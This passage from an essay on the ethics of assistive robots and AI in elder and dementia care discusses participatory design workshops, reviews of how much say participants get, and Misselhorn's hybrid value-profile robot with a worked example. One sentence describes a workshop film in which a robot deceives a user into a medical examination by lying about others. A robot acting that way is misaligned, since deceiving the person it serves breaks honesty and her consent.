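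EETAS (Ethical Trade-offs in Autonomous Systems) turns such a discussion into a game. Menon, Carta and colleagues developed it for robots at an early stage of design (*Improving Public Engagement with Ethical Complexities of Assistive Robots*). The robot's developers first describe in plain language what it will do. They also work with the workshop's facilitator to choose relevant principles, such as obedience, privacy and physical safety, and participants can add others.

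Teams of four to ten people then invent situations in which two principles conflict. A user might ask the robot for an alcoholic drink that could harm him, or want privacy in a slippery bathroom where he also needs help. Teams that run out of ideas can use a list of prompts borrowed from industrial safety analysis. The prompt "too much", applied to privacy, might suggest a robot that stays out of the bathroom even after its user has fallen. Each team has a block, similar to a wooden toy, with sliding bars that each stand for two competing principles. The team moves a bar to show how far it would favour one principle over the other.

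In the second phase, two teams exchange situations and score each other. A team earns one point for a situation that the other team accepts as valid, two for agreeing among themselves on what the robot should do, and three for naming feasible conditions under which they would accept different behaviour. This scoring encourages people to look for compromises, which suits many everyday conflicts, but a team misses out on the two points for agreement if one member holds to a principled objection.

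In a pilot with fewer than 20 people and an imaginary robot, participants without a background in robotics rated their understanding of the ethical trade-offs at 2.6 out of 5 before the workshop and 3.8 afterwards. Ratings from those with a robotics background rose from 3.4 to 4.2. The teams used the sliding bars for 45% of the first phase but hardly used them in the second, when they had to settle on the robot's behaviour. These results are evidence that participants felt better informed, but they don't show that a robot's design changed. The participants were also very different from the intended users, since 93% had a background in design and their average age was 37.

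Menon and colleagues recognise that such workshops attract the wrong people, so they developed a digital version for those who cannot or will not attend. A participant watches short films of a robot in awkward situations and moves sliders on a screen, alone and at her own pace. In one film, the robot gets a user to agree to a medical examination by falsely telling her that the others present have already had theirs. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that participants no longer choose the films and principles, because the facilitator and developers do. In Delgado's terms, this moves the frail people whom the digital version is meant to reach from collaboration back to consultation.

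### A dashboard for dementia caregivers

A real project shows more clearly what participants contribute and what they tend to miss. Lukkien (2024), in *Making Co-Design More Responsible*, studied HAAL, in which organisations from the Netherlands, Italy, Taiwan and Denmark developed a dashboard for professional caregivers of people with dementia. It brings together sensor data on sleep, eating, movement, mood and medication. The project involved people in four steps:

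| Step | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146, including nurses, psychologists, managers, people with dementia and relatives | Discussed in focus groups what a dashboard could be useful for |
| 2 | 48, mainly care staff, data specialists and managers | Tried out the devices and ranked them, and the data they produce, from "must have" to "won't have" |
| 3 | 21 data specialists and innovation staff, some of them part-time nurses | Sketched three dashboard pages that the project team had selected |
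| 4 | 33, including caregivers and alarm-centre staff | Carried out six tasks on a clickable mock-up and discussed it |

The team used the results of the first step to make a rough mock-up and those of the third to make a clickable one. Meanwhile, separate researchers asked the project's own members about possible harms and benefits, in workshops and in a survey that 12 people completed and five more partly completed. In the survey, the researchers described a simple dashboard that displays data and a more advanced one that predicts problems and recommends action, and asked what could go right or wrong with each.

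The co-design participants pointed out that more AI could increase privacy, because a dashboard that shows caregivers only significant changes and alerts exposes less of a person's life than one that shows everything. The project members had missed this connection. The participants also suggested that an alarm could display a room number instead of a name, and that caregivers should get the advanced functions gradually. Only three of the 17 survey respondents mentioned privacy.

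The project members discussed possible long-term effects in more depth. Some feared that caregivers would come to trust the computer over their own observations and overlook the person behind the data. One pointed out that false warnings could lead staff to restrict people with dementia unnecessarily. They also proposed remedies, such as a feedback button, alarm thresholds for each client and training. Only one participant in the co-design sessions had mentioned training.

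Users can think about risks, but people tend to answer the question they are asked. The survey asked directly about harms, whereas the co-design sessions mostly asked what the dashboard should do. Lukkien reaches a similar conclusion and recommends that facilitators alternate between opportunities and harms, using concrete examples of technology that has gone wrong.

Timing also mattered. Participants raised the risk of overloading caregivers with data, and the need for people to keep the final decision, only in the fourth step, when they saw a mock-up. The team had already chosen the pages and the data by then. Although the dashboard is entirely about people with dementia, they appear among the participants only in the first step. Lukkien writes that designers should find out their views even when somebody else uses the system.

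### Craft materials in San Francisco

In *They Make Us Old Before We're Old*, Estrada and colleagues (2024) gave older people much more freedom to invent. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, spent four months preparing a workshop with a senior centre in the Tenderloin, a San Francisco neighbourhood with high rates of poverty and drug use. Thirteen people with an average age of 70 attended four 90-minute sessions and made over 50 prototypes from craft materials.

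The first session introduced "Toilet Buddy", an intelligent toilet that analyses its users' health and chats with them. One man said he would take a hammer to it. The facilitators had presented the toilet as hypothetical so that people would feel free to reject it, and revealed only afterwards that similar products exist. The other sessions were about a voice assistant that asks about its owner's health, reports to the doctor and keeps her company. Each group chose a situation, listed good and bad consequences and built modifications to address the bad ones.

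The participants wanted control before anything else. They designed keys, buttons that send medical information to the doctor but not the family, and glasses that hide the wearer from the system. Once they had this protection, they became more interested in what the assistant could do. A woman with dementia thought it might help her find words and wouldn't get annoyed, as some people do, when she repeats herself.

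They also described dangers that an engineer with a list of values could easily overlook. Several talked about caregivers who steal, including some who take a patient's pain medication. One woman designed a doorway camera that checks a caregiver's money on arrival and departure and locks the door if the amount is wrong. She may not have considered how this would affect caregivers, but she had recognised that many assistive systems wrongly assume anyone in a caregiving role can be trusted. The rehabilitation robot described earlier, for example, has rules that refer many problems to "the nurse". The people in the Tenderloin instead trusted particular individuals. So and colleagues therefore suggest that a user should be able to signal discreetly whether she is alone, with someone she trusts or with someone she does not, and that the assistant should limit what it says accordingly.

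This design idea has not yet led to a changed product. So and colleagues were building their own voice assistants and held the workshop to identify problems in advance, but they write that they do not know how much its results will shape later work. The participants' average rating of 9.56 out of 10 for the workshop measures how much they enjoyed it.

The workshop also revealed a problem that giving participants more power would not solve. People who demanded invisibility for themselves designed implants that homeless people could not lose and a video feed from their tents. So and colleagues note that such designs compromise privacy more than the participants would have accepted for themselves. Even the participants did not speak freely about everything. Six of the 13 had identified as LGBTQ+ on a form, but none of them told the group about their own experience of it.

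### How much participants get to decide

Most projects offer far less than the Tenderloin workshop did. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design AI, in fields from education to healthcare:

| What happened | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Participants influenced the user interface | 80 |
| The project's leaders chose the participants | 74 |
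| The team met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Participants helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants influenced the model itself, such as its inputs or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Community members took part throughout the project | 3 |
| Participants could decide against using AI | 0 |

The zero in the last row is partly due to how the papers were selected, since a community that decided against AI would not have produced a paper about designing an AI system. The other figures are harder to attribute to selection. For the watch, most of these projects would have asked residents about the colour and wording of the prompts, while engineers decided when the watch calls a nurse.

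The results look somewhat better in a later count limited to assistive technology. Dharmansyah and colleagues found 15 studies from 2015 to 2025 in which older people took part in designing AI-based assistive technology. The reviewers rated three as genuine co-design, meaning that participants shared authority over design choices and had a documented influence on the product. Most of the rest were consultative, and the reviewers found tokenistic involvement in two. Older people usually took part at the beginning, to describe their lives, and at the end, to test the result, but less often while teams generated ideas and built prototypes. Two of the three co-design studies have the same first author and concern conversational robots, so the evidence that genuine co-design is feasible comes from very few teams. Studies of technology for people with cognitive impairment involved them mainly as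 evaluators or through proxies.

Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had run such projects, and few defended current practice as ideal. They described deadlines, targets set by management, and funding that runs out before a relationship with a community has formed. Some argued that a little participation still helps. One admitted that "participatory" often means two hours, but called this "better than nothing" and objected that full participation would leave people no time for their own lives.

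Both replies have some force. A resident should not have to attend weekly meetings for two years to get a watch that suits her, and a two-hour consultation may be enough to discover that the prompts frighten people. But a consultation that short can be worse than none if the company then tells buyers that residents designed the watch, because care homes may not ask questions they otherwise would have. A team can easily avoid this by stating which decisions the participants made, which they only commented on and which were never open to them.

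### Small groups and unfamiliar devices

Critics also point out that the groups are small. The studies that Dharmansyah and colleagues reviewed had between 12 and 97 older participants, where reported. Whether that is enough depends on how a team uses the results. A team can learn from one account of a caregiver stealing painkillers that a system should not trust every caregiver, but it cannot learn from thirteen people how common such theft is, or whether most older Americans would accept a camera at the door to prevent it. A team that wants to set a default for thousands of users also needs a survey, preferably one whose questions come from the workshop.

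The objection that participants judge technology they have never used is harder to answer. In a discussion, people may reject a device they would come to like, or welcome one they would hate after a week. The participants in HAAL saw some of the most important problems only when they had something to click on. Asking people only once the product is finished would solve this, but their answers would come too late to change much.

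Designers can consult people sooner by lending them equipment that already exists. In the small study behind *The ethical evaluation of assistive technology for practitioners*, people with dementia and their carers received assistive devices, at home or in residential care, and researchers consulted them about the ethical questions. People who have lived with a motion sensor can say a good deal about a new one. Koehler (2026), in a dissertation on digital technologies for dementia, concludes that involving people with dementia in user-centred design is feasible, though advanced dementia poses its own problems. For systems that do not exist yet, testing a rough prototype in someone's home probably reveals more than holding another focus group.

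None of this helps with a device that keeps making decisions after the workshop ends, because nobody can consult the residents each time the watch has to choose between a prompt and a call. One researcher interviewed by Delgado and colleagues faced this problem with a volunteer-run service that had to make each allocation of resources in about a minute. People could not vote a hundred times a day, so the team asked selected participants to train models to decide in their place.

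## Combining a fixed framework with a learned value profile

In home care, the person who trains a system can also be the person it makes decisions for. In Misselhorn's hybrid design, a physically frail person living at home teaches her robot how to weigh a fixed list of values.

### Why home care calls for a hybrid

Misselhorn thinks that whether a top-down, bottom-up or hybrid approach is best depends on what a system is for and where people use it. A self-driving car affects pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to its owner's values, so the owner's value profile should not govern its behaviour. A robot in a private home, however, mostly affects the person who lives there.

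For that setting, Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, relies on two ideas from political philosophy. The first is John Rawls's "reasonable pluralism", the idea that careful, rational people can still disagree about moral questions, partly because they weigh the same considerations differently and judge them from different life experiences. The second is normative individualism, the view that a moral decision must be justified by the concerns and interests of the people it affects. If ethicists have no special authority to settle such disagreements, and the decision mainly affects the woman in the armchair, then she should make it. Misselhorn also rejects the Andersons' more recent attempt to give public opinion some weight through crowd-sourced data, because she thinks it would only add the majority's paternalism to that of the experts.

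Misselhorn wants the user to set the weights, but she wants the list of values to be fixed and to include several values. Her example is Utilibot, a robot that Christopher Cloos proposed in 2005. It would monitor its user's pulse, blood pressure and blood oxygen, build a medical profile, and choose the action that would probably most benefit the user's health and well-being. It might detect an approaching heart attack, but it would also record and pass on a great deal of sensitive data, and its design does not treat the loss of privacy as a harm. A robot that served only its user's well-being would also have to help the user insult the neighbours if the user enjoyed it, so Misselhorn wants the robot to disregard wishes to offend or injure others.

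The same reasoning limits who can use the system. Misselhorn designed it for people who are mentally unimpaired but too frail to manage at home without help, and who cannot afford a human carer or do not want one. She excludes care homes. Her proposal therefore does not cover the watch for care-home residents with dementia, or many other assistive devices.

### From interviews to a robot in use

In interviews, researchers first ask people who need care which values matter to them. They then sort the answers using the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen. It identifies what people must be able to do or be to flourish, and holds that they are morally entitled to it. These capabilities include living, being healthy, keeping one's bodily integrity, using one's mind and senses, and forming one's own idea of a good life. Misselhorn also wants ethicists to discuss the answers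 with the interviewees in focus groups, in case some have learned to expect too little for themselves.

Her two papers relate the interviews to the theory slightly differently. In the 2019 paper, the interviews produce the list of values, which is then categorised using the capabilities. The 2024 paper starts with the capabilities and uses the interviews to specify what they mean in care. Suppose a widower says that keeping the garden as his wife left it matters most to him. In the earlier version this goes on the list, but in the later one it has to fit under a capability.

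In the second step, researchers write scenarios in which the values conflict. One of Misselhorn's examples is how often and how obtrusively the robot should intervene when somebody is not moving, which sets autonomy against health. Another is whether it should constantly record the user's medical condition and report it to a hospital, which sets privacy against health. A very private person might decide to keep the robot off the internet. Researchers also need to test the wording of the scenarios, because people may judge a case differently when it is about themselves than when it is about strangers.

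In the third step, programmers turn the scenarios into algorithms. Misselhorn says very little about how to do this, although the faults in ALMI's three short rules suggest that a lot can go wrong at this step.

In the fourth step, which takes place in the user's home, the robot presents scenarios, the user chooses between options, and the software infers how she ranks the values. Misselhorn suggested in 2019 that emotion-recognition software might eventually help interpret the user's reactions. By 2024 Misselhorn saw an advantage in asking the user openly, even if it is cumbersome. A robot that inferred the profile from the user's behaviour would have to watch her first, and might violate her privacy before it had learned how much she values it.

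After training, the robot keeps adjusting the profile as the user judges its decisions, and she can override it at any time. It also monitors itself, reports regularly on whether it is working properly, and switches itself off if it has a serious safety problem. In Misselhorn's design, it then informs the user, but a woman who depends on the robot and lives alone would probably want it to inform someone else too.

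| Step | Approach |
|---|---|
| Interviews, sorted by capabilities | Participatory, because people who need care name the values; top-down, because a theory orders them |
| Conflict scenarios | Top-down: researchers choose the conflicts and the options |
| Algorithms | Top-down: engineers decide how to measure each value |
| Training | Bottom-up: the software learns from one user's choices |
| Adjustment in use | Bottom-up for the profile; top-down for self-monitoring and shutdown |

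Participation is fairly limited. In Delgado and colleagues' terms, the interviewees are consulted, and the eventual user sets the weights but has no say over the list or the scenarios.

### Two people who have stopped moving

An example with invented numbers shows what a profile can change. Vera and Ida each live alone with the same model of robot. After training, Vera's profile gives health a weight of 2/3 and autonomy 1/3, and Ida's gives the reverse. The designers have assigned one point of health concern to every ten minutes without movement during the day. They have also given each intervention a score for intrusion: two points for a blinking lamp and six for asking aloud whether she is all right. The robot intervenes as soon as

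> health weight × (minutes without movement ÷ 10) ≥ autonomy weight × intrusion

For the spoken question, the two sides of the sum are equal after 30 minutes for Vera (2/3 × 3 = 1/3 × 6) and after 120 minutes for Ida (1/3 × 12 = 2/3 × 6). The designers have also set a safety limit that neither woman can change. The robot must ask within 90 minutes, and if it gets no answer within five minutes, it calls an emergency contact.

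| Minutes without movement | Vera | Ida |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp blinks | 10 | 40 |
| Spoken question, by profile alone | 30 | 120 |
| Spoken question, with the safety limit | 30 | 90 |
| Call, if she does not answer | 35 | 95 |

If both women have a stroke in their armchairs at two o'clock, the robot calls Vera's contact at 2:35 and Ida's at 3:35. Without the limit, it wouldn't call Ida's contact until 4:05. Ida may think years of undisturbed afternoons are worth an hour's delay, but she can only agree to the delay if somebody has told her about it. Asking her during training how often she would like to be disturbed doesn't inform her of it.

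The designers' points matter as much as the women's weights. If the designers score the spoken question at three points instead of six, Ida's robot asks after 60 minutes. The robot would do the same under the original scoring if she valued health and autonomy equally. If this exact choice came up during training, her answers could correct for a bad score. But a profile is also meant to guide the robot in situations the user was never asked about, and there it is easy to mistake the designers' scores for her values.

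The 90-minute limit is an addition to Misselhorn's design. She fixes which values count but sets no minimum weight for any of them, so a user could presumably train the robot to give health almost no weight. Poulsen and Burmeister (2019) do include such limits in *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots*. They divide values into "intrinsic" ones, such as safety, which designers build in permanently, and "extrinsic" ones, such as quietness or social connectedness, which each patient ranks.

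### What developers have built

Misselhorn wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet implemented her approach, and her 2024 article still presents it as a proposal. The German research project DAAN (Design Adaptive Ambient Notification Environments) did build prototypes. According to the University of Stuttgart, one of the partners, they were meant to help people in the early stages of dementia live independently for longer. Misselhorn's design leaves out this group.

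Wiehr, Witte and colleagues (2016), in *Challenges in Designing and Implementing Adaptive Ambient Notification Environments*, envision a system that learns a user's habits before his mental abilities decline, using sensors in his clothes and belongings. Their fictional user, Bob, walks to the park after lunch in fine weather and stops at a café. If he later starts spending his afternoons in front of the television, the system switches to an "executive phase" and gently prompts him to go out, perhaps with birdsong or a light pointing towards the door. In rain, it might suggest the swimming pool. Project members in Berlin explored knitted fabric as a way to deliver such notifications (Bredies, Fransén Waldhör and Vierne, 2019, *DAAN. Design of Ambient Assistive Notification Systems*).

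Philosophers on the project worked out how urgently the system should remind people of different things. Forgetting to drink is worse than forgetting to water the flowers, for example, so a glass on the table might vibrate as a reminder, and the team could define when the system should tell relatives that the user had ignored it. But as Wiehr and colleagues describe it, the system learns what Bob does and not how he weighs his health against being left in peace, and his behaviour may not show his priorities. He may have gone to the café to meet a friend who has since died, and the designers, not Bob, judged that an afternoon of television is a change for the worse.

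Poulsen and Burmeister come closer to a learned value profile, but they call their framework "purely theoretical". They tested the idea by describing a medicine-delivery robot to four experts and then to people in an online survey, which 50 of 102 respondents completed. In one scenario, the robot arrives at the bedroom of a patient who has overslept and, unknown to the robot, is only partly dressed. The robot knocks if the patient ranks privacy highest, and lets itself in if she ranks social connectedness highest and privacy low. Of the 50 who completed the survey, 45 felt the robot treated them as they would wish in the first case and 38 in the second.

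These figures show that many people like the idea of a robot that adapts to them, but they are weak evidence about the intended users because only 12 of those who completed the survey were aged 50 to 79. The scenario also shows that a robot cannot identify exceptions from a general ranking of values alone. A woman who loves unexpected visitors may still not want one while she is getting dressed. A correct ranking also does not help if the robot misunderstands the highest-ranked value. In the survey's other scenario, where dignity ranked highest, 25 of the 50 respondents said that the robot had not treated them as they would wish.

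### The system as a moral avatar

Misselhorn writes that a hybrid system would ideally act as its user's moral avatar, representing or extending her moral character. She thinks it might protect the user's autonomy better than relatives or carers, who can be tempted to impose their own values. For example, an anxious daughter may look in on Ida every half hour regardless of what Ida wants, while a robot that follows Ida's profile will not. This is plausible, but whether a learned profile represents a person better than her daughter could is an empirical question.

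Whether an accurate profile of someone's values increases her autonomy depends on what autonomy means. Misselhorn mostly means a person's capacity to live by the values she cherishes most, and an accurate profile clearly helps with that. If autonomy means making one's own decisions, accuracy is not enough. A butler who always guesses correctly gives his employer what she wants without her deciding anything. Misselhorn considers a Kantian version of this worry, that people who delegate moral decisions to a machine give up part of their autonomy and dignity. She replies that the avatar decides only where the user cannot, that training it makes the user exercise her own moral judgement, and that the user can always override it.

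The override does not help when the user most needs an avatar. If Ida is unconscious, she cannot correct what the robot decides for her. If she is awake and attentive, she can, but she could also have decided for herself. Misselhorn's argument works best between these extremes, when Ida has forgotten a tablet or has sat still for a long time. The robot then mainly decides when to draw her attention to something, and she decides what to do about it. Such reminders are also why Misselhorn prefers this robot to one that the user steers by remote control, since nobody can steer a robot to remind her of something she has forgotten.

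Calling a set of weights a "moral character" is also generous. Misselhorn acknowledges that the system could not reflect on its moral reasons or change them by itself, and regards this as an advantage, because a robot that questioned its own moral decisions could endanger its user. But people reconsider their values, and a profile records only the values they held when they last answered. It may even keep those values from changing. If Ida's robot hardly ever speaks to her, she has few chances to discover that she would now enjoy being asked how she is.

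Some care ethicists reject the aim entirely because they think that care rests on dependence and vulnerability and that autonomy is the wrong value to guide it. Misselhorn finds it patronising to tell frail people that they are wrong to want independence, but she accepts that nobody should be forced to use such a system and that it must not leave people isolated.

### When she acts against her own profile

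Suppose Vera, who ranks health first, wants to skip her evening tablet on her birthday so that she can drink with her guests. The robot reminds her, and she tells it to stop. The robot cannot tell from this behaviour whether she is making an exception, her values have changed, the profile was wrong all along, or she is giving in to a temptation that she will regret tomorrow.

Misselhorn is not entirely clear about when the user can override the system. In one passage, the user can override decisions that do not match her value profile, which would let Vera correct a misreading but not depart from an accurate profile. Elsewhere, Misselhorn writes that the user must be able to correct the system's decisions at any time. The second version is much easier to defend. Under the first, the robot could keep nagging Vera in the name of her own values, and she would find this paternalism harder to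 argue with than her daughter's.

Obeying Vera now and revising her profile are separate decisions, so the robot can stop at once, leave the weights unchanged, and ask her about them only if she keeps skipping tablets. Poulsen and Burmeister include a process for confirming a patient's values with her, her guardians and other carers, but one of their experts warned that a robot that constantly did this could become "insufferable". Some people want to be held to a resolution, such as drinking less. They could tell the robot so in advance, which is safer than letting it infer from a profile that they want to be overruled.

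DAAN's philosophers set a different limit. Hauke Behrendt, one of them, told the University of Stuttgart that the system should only point out options and leave the decision to the user, as long as the options exclude overtly self-damaging behaviour. He also asked whether the system should remind a drinker that he has not yet reached his limit, which a system that had learned only the drinker's habits might well do.

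### Who fixes the fixed part

Someone has to decide what counts as self-damaging, which brings back the dispute the hybrid was supposed to avoid. Misselhorn denies that ethicists have the authority to make binding decisions about other people's care. Nussbaum and Sen are also theorists, and a user who disagrees with their approach could ask why it should bind her.

Misselhorn has a reasonable answer for the list of values. The list is broad and includes the freedom to form one's own idea of a good life. People who need care help to specify it, and each user decides how much each item matters. Nearly everyone would find something they care about on it. The answer is less convincing for the scenarios, the intrusion scores and any safety limit, which also belong to the fixed part but which users cannot weigh.

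The capabilities approach does not settle the question of the 90 minutes either. It may entitle Ida to help staying healthy, but Nussbaum distinguishes having a capability from using it. Someone with plenty of food, for example, may choose to fast. Ida could accept that she is entitled to a robot that checks on her and still decline the check. To justify imposing it, the designers would need another argument, for instance that a woman who has had a stroke can no longer decline anything.

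Poulsen and Burmeister show how hard it is to draw the line between fixed and adjustable values. They treat privacy as an intrinsic value when a robot bathes a patient, so designers would guarantee it. When the robot delivers medicine, the patient ranks privacy along with consent and dignity. There may be good reasons for treating the two tasks differently, but the researchers made that choice, and a patient who ranks consent low may not realise what she has given up.

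Misselhorn's argument for letting one person set the weights also assumes that only one person is affected. If Vera and Ida were sisters who shared a living room, each could have her own robot with her own profile, but Ida would still hear Vera's robot ask its question after half an hour. Somebody would have to decide whether to follow Vera's wish to be asked or Ida's wish to be left alone, and neither profile would contain the answer.

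## Who decides which values count

Vera and Ida share a living room, and someone has to decide between them, or at least decide how they should settle the matter. Every assistive device that affects more than one person raises the same question of who decides. Experts and lawmakers could set the values, a system could learn them from patterns in people's judgements, or the people affected could set them.

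At present, developers often decide which values count. *The Ethics of Electronic Tracking Devices in Dementia Care*, an interview study, describes how developers of tracking devices try to balance conflicting values. One recalled a search for a missing man that ended after a few hours at a petrol station near the house. A developer who remembers such a search knows how valuable a tracker is to a family, but may think less about what it is like to wear one. *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* adds that commercial opportunities, technological ambitions and the wish to save money also drive development. If nobody else claims the authority to choose the values, the people who build and buy the devices will choose them by default.

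### The case for experts and lawmakers

The argument for ethicists runs roughly as follows:

1. Some moral judgements about care are better supported than others.
2. People trained in ethics, with time to compare cases and test arguments, are more likely to reach the better-supported ones.
3. Designers should take their values from whoever is most likely to be right.
4. Designers should therefore take their values from ethicists.

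Few people would deny the first premise after imagining a robot that frightens a patient into swallowing her tablets. The second is also plausible up to a point. Schicktanz and colleagues list what ethical reflection on a technology involves, including recognising problems, considering the facts, knowing ethical theories, and checking that a decision breaks no undisputed rules. A philosopher has probably practised these more than an exhausted daughter has. But the last item on the list is that society must see the whole procedure as legitimate, and practice cannot ensure that. Schicktanz and colleagues also warn that ethicists' own prejudices can bias their reasoning.

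Lawmakers claim authority because people elected them, whether or not they judge well. Their claim is strongest when a resident's family and carers all agree on something she does not want. Köhler, Perry and colleagues (2024) explain in *Ethics, design, and implementation criteria of digital assistive technologies* that German law requires sufficient justification and a court decision for physical restraint. People in their study regarded door-locking systems as a form of physical restraint, so a resident's family and care home cannot simply agree between themselves to use one.

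Laws and official strategies are less useful for choosing among values, because agreement on the words can hide disagreement about their meaning. According to the University of Southern Denmark, a study of European dementia strategies found that almost all countries emphasise person-centred care, dignity and autonomy, but mean different things by these terms.

### Misselhorn's case against ethical experts

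Misselhorn rejects the second and third premises of the argument for ethicists. Her own argument has this structure:

1. Careful people hold many incompatible views of what is good, and it is unclear what would distinguish an expert among them.
2. A moral decision must be justified in the light of the concerns and interests of the people it affects.
3. The most direct and least paternalistic way to take these into account is to ask those people which values matter most to them.
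4. Designers should therefore take the values from the people affected.

Misselhorn points out that the Andersons departed from W. D. Ross, whose theory of duties they adapted. Ross relied on the moral intuitions of "thoughtful and well-educated people", whereas the Andersons relied on those of ethicists. Misselhorn suggests that we may all be experts on the moral situations we meet in everyday life. For example, a woman who has been washed by strangers for three years knows things about dignity that an ethicist may not.

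The first premise proves less than it seems to, because people who disagree about the good life can still agree that a robot must not trick its owner out of her savings. The Andersons want machines to act only where ethicists agree. Misselhorn would reply that many everyday decisions in care fall outside that agreement. The argument for relying on ethicists is weak for those decisions.

The argument also has a gap between its second and third premises. An ethicist could accept that only the residents' interests count and still claim to judge those interests better than the residents do. To rule this out, Misselhorn needs her further claim that people in a liberal democracy have the right to choose their own conception of the good. The argument then no longer depends on whether ethicists judge well, because a resident may reject even good advice about how to live.

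The conclusion leaves open which of the affected people should decide. Misselhorn counts relatives and caregivers among them, as well as the person who needs care. If a woman does not want to be tracked but her son cannot sleep unless she is tracked, a decision must take both their concerns into account, and asking them does not resolve their disagreement.

### What a pattern can correct

A designer might hope to avoid the dispute by collecting many people's judgements. The argument is that one person's judgement may be mistaken or self-serving, but individual mistakes tend to cancel out when many people judge the same case, so the overall pattern is a safer guide than any single opinion.

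Combining people's answers works when they are estimating the same thing, such as the length of a corridor, and their errors go in different directions. It fails if they share a prejudice, because a shared error does not cancel out. It also fails if they want different things. When one resident wants to be left alone and another wants to be found quickly, neither has made a mistake that the other's answer could correct.

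### How far people disagree

Professionals largely agree on the ethical problems. Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues (2019) interviewed 20 health professionals and researchers (ten in Switzerland, six in Italy and four in Germany) for *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*. They shared concerns about patients' ability to consent, the handling of data, unequal access to expensive devices, and the loss of human contact. The interviewer asked about costs, which may partly explain the concern about access.

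The professionals disagreed about robotic pets. One doctor disliked them because using them felt like deceiving people. Another interviewee saw no ethical problem as long as the patient felt comfortable, and compared the robot to a child's toy car. They also disagreed about who should decide. One insisted that patients must be able to switch off a tracker temporarily when they do not want to be observed. Another thought such decisions should fall mainly to caregivers because patients do not foresee the consequences.

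This is some evidence against leaving the choice of values to professionals as though they all held one view. It is weaker evidence against leaving the choice to ethicists, since the interviewees were mostly doctors and psychologists. Wangmo and colleagues also interviewed no users or relatives.

Köhler and colleagues invited 27 people from different groups, of whom 13 took part. Seven discussed assistive technology in general at two tables, and the other six met online to talk about getting around outdoors. In both discussions, participants emphasised the autonomy of people with dementia. They thought users should be able to refuse a device's help even if this made them somewhat less safe. Köhler and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which relatives put safety first, and with a review in which relatives preferred to coerce people into using a device.

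The composition of the groups may explain the difference. Only one of the 13 participants, the spouse of a person with dementia, took part as a relative. Both people with dementia were in the online group. Among the other participants, a table made up of a nursing manager, a strategy manager for digital care and a nursing researcher asked who should switch a device off if its user refuses it, the user or the device itself.

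The most direct comparison of users and relatives is *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance* (Löbe and Petersen, 2025), which analyses separate interviews with 12 people with dementia and 15 family caregivers in Germany. The interviewers used short comic strips to present a GPS bracelet, a camera system that recognises negative emotions, and a device that helps people dress.

People with dementia generally rated privacy highly, while many caregivers were willing to limit both privacy and independence for safety. One man with dementia predicted that a person with a tracker would be reproached afterwards for going somewhere he wasn't supposed to. Another, a retired engineer, could imagine a caregiver finding the dressing device helpful, but he considered it a toy.

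People within each group want different things, so a designer who assumed that users want freedom and relatives want safety would misjudge many of them. Some people with dementia did not want the extra independence, because they feared accidents and preferred to rely on others. Some would accept more risk to go out alone. Caregivers disagreed about the emotion camera. One welcomed a warning that might prevent an argument, while another said that aggression is part of life and compared constant calming to putting someone on drugs.

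Most of the interviewees with dementia were at an early stage, and most had never used the devices. Löbe and Petersen also compare the two groups rather than members of the same family. Their interviews therefore show that a husband and wife may want different things, but they don't show how often this happens.

Schicktanz and colleagues describe two outlooks among people with dementia, so values do not divide simply between users and relatives. Some people want directions without alerts, which the researchers call "individual self-determination". Others are willing to be tracked for their carers' sake, which the researchers call "relational autonomy", and would also accept the tracking of others. Schicktanz and colleagues conclude that there is no empirical justification for giving everyone the same value profile.

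These findings are probably not independent of one another, so counting each publication separately would overstate how many people were interviewed. The final report by Schicktanz and colleagues on their German dementia project describes 27 interviews, with 12 people with dementia and 15 relatives, and lists Löbe and Petersen among the staff. *Value preference profiles and ethical compliance quantification* (2024), which derives idealised value profiles from interviews, and *Social aspects of privacy in technologically assisted dementia care* also rely on 27 interviews. The interviews show that both outlooks exist, but not how common either is.

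### Wishes that people have learned to have

Somebody who agrees to be tracked to relieve her daughter may be generous, or she may have learned to think of herself as a burden. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when people want little because poverty, oppression or other bad conditions have lowered their expectations. Misselhorn's examples are old people who do not believe they deserve certain treatments or who, at the extreme, feel so useless that they doubt their right to live.

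Adaptive preferences are another argument for letting experts decide which values count. If designers give people what they ask for, those who have learned to ask for little because they have had little will go on getting little. An expert who knows what people are entitled to could correct this by overruling them.

Misselhorn prefers discussion in interviews or focus groups. Its main advantage is that it can distinguish cases that look identical on a questionnaire. An ethicist could ask the woman whether she would still want the tracker if her daughter had paid help. If so, she may simply like the idea of being found; otherwise, her wish depends on the shortage of help. That wish may still be sensible while the shortage lasts, and refusing her the tracker would leave both women worse off. It would be better to find the daughter some help, which neither an expert's veto nor a better tracker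 provides.

An expert who overrules people's preferences may also mistake modest preferences for damaged ones. For example, a man who has never wanted much company does not need a robot that tries to make him more sociable. If the ethicist discusses the suggestion with him, he can say so and reject it.

Discussion can still put pressure on people. Those used to pleasing doctors may also try to please ethicists, and an ethicist who keeps asking until she hears a more demanding answer is in effect overruling the person. Somebody also has to judge when the person's answers are no longer distorted. It would help to give the person a few weeks to think and then have somebody else ask again.

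A more practical difficulty is that in Misselhorn's design, ethicists join the interview stage but not the user's training of the robot at home. A woman who thinks she deserves little could accept an excellent list of values and then give her own comfort almost no weight, and no ethicist would be there to ask why. A generous default would probably do her more good than a focus group she never attended, because she could decline it but wouldn't have to ask for it.

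### Four ways to settle a disagreement

Suppose ten residents of a care home wear the watch. Six want it to call a nurse after one failed prompt, and the other four want it to give directions but never call anyone. The table shows what might happen under each approach.

| Approach | How it settles the disagreement | Result | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | One rule for all | A call after one failed prompt | The four who want no calls |
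| Bottom-up, trained on everyone's choices | An average or a majority | A call after some middle number, or after one | Possibly all ten, or the same four |
| Participatory | A negotiated compromise | For example, calls only at night or near an exit | Whoever bargains badly or cannot attend |
| Hybrid | Personal settings | Six watches call and four do not | Residents who wait while nurses answer calls; anyone stuck with an unsuitable default |

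A single rule is easy for nurses to remember and for an inspector to check. It may also be the only fair way to protect people who cannot bargain. But whoever makes the rule has to choose a side, and the four residents lose their privacy for a benefit they did not want.

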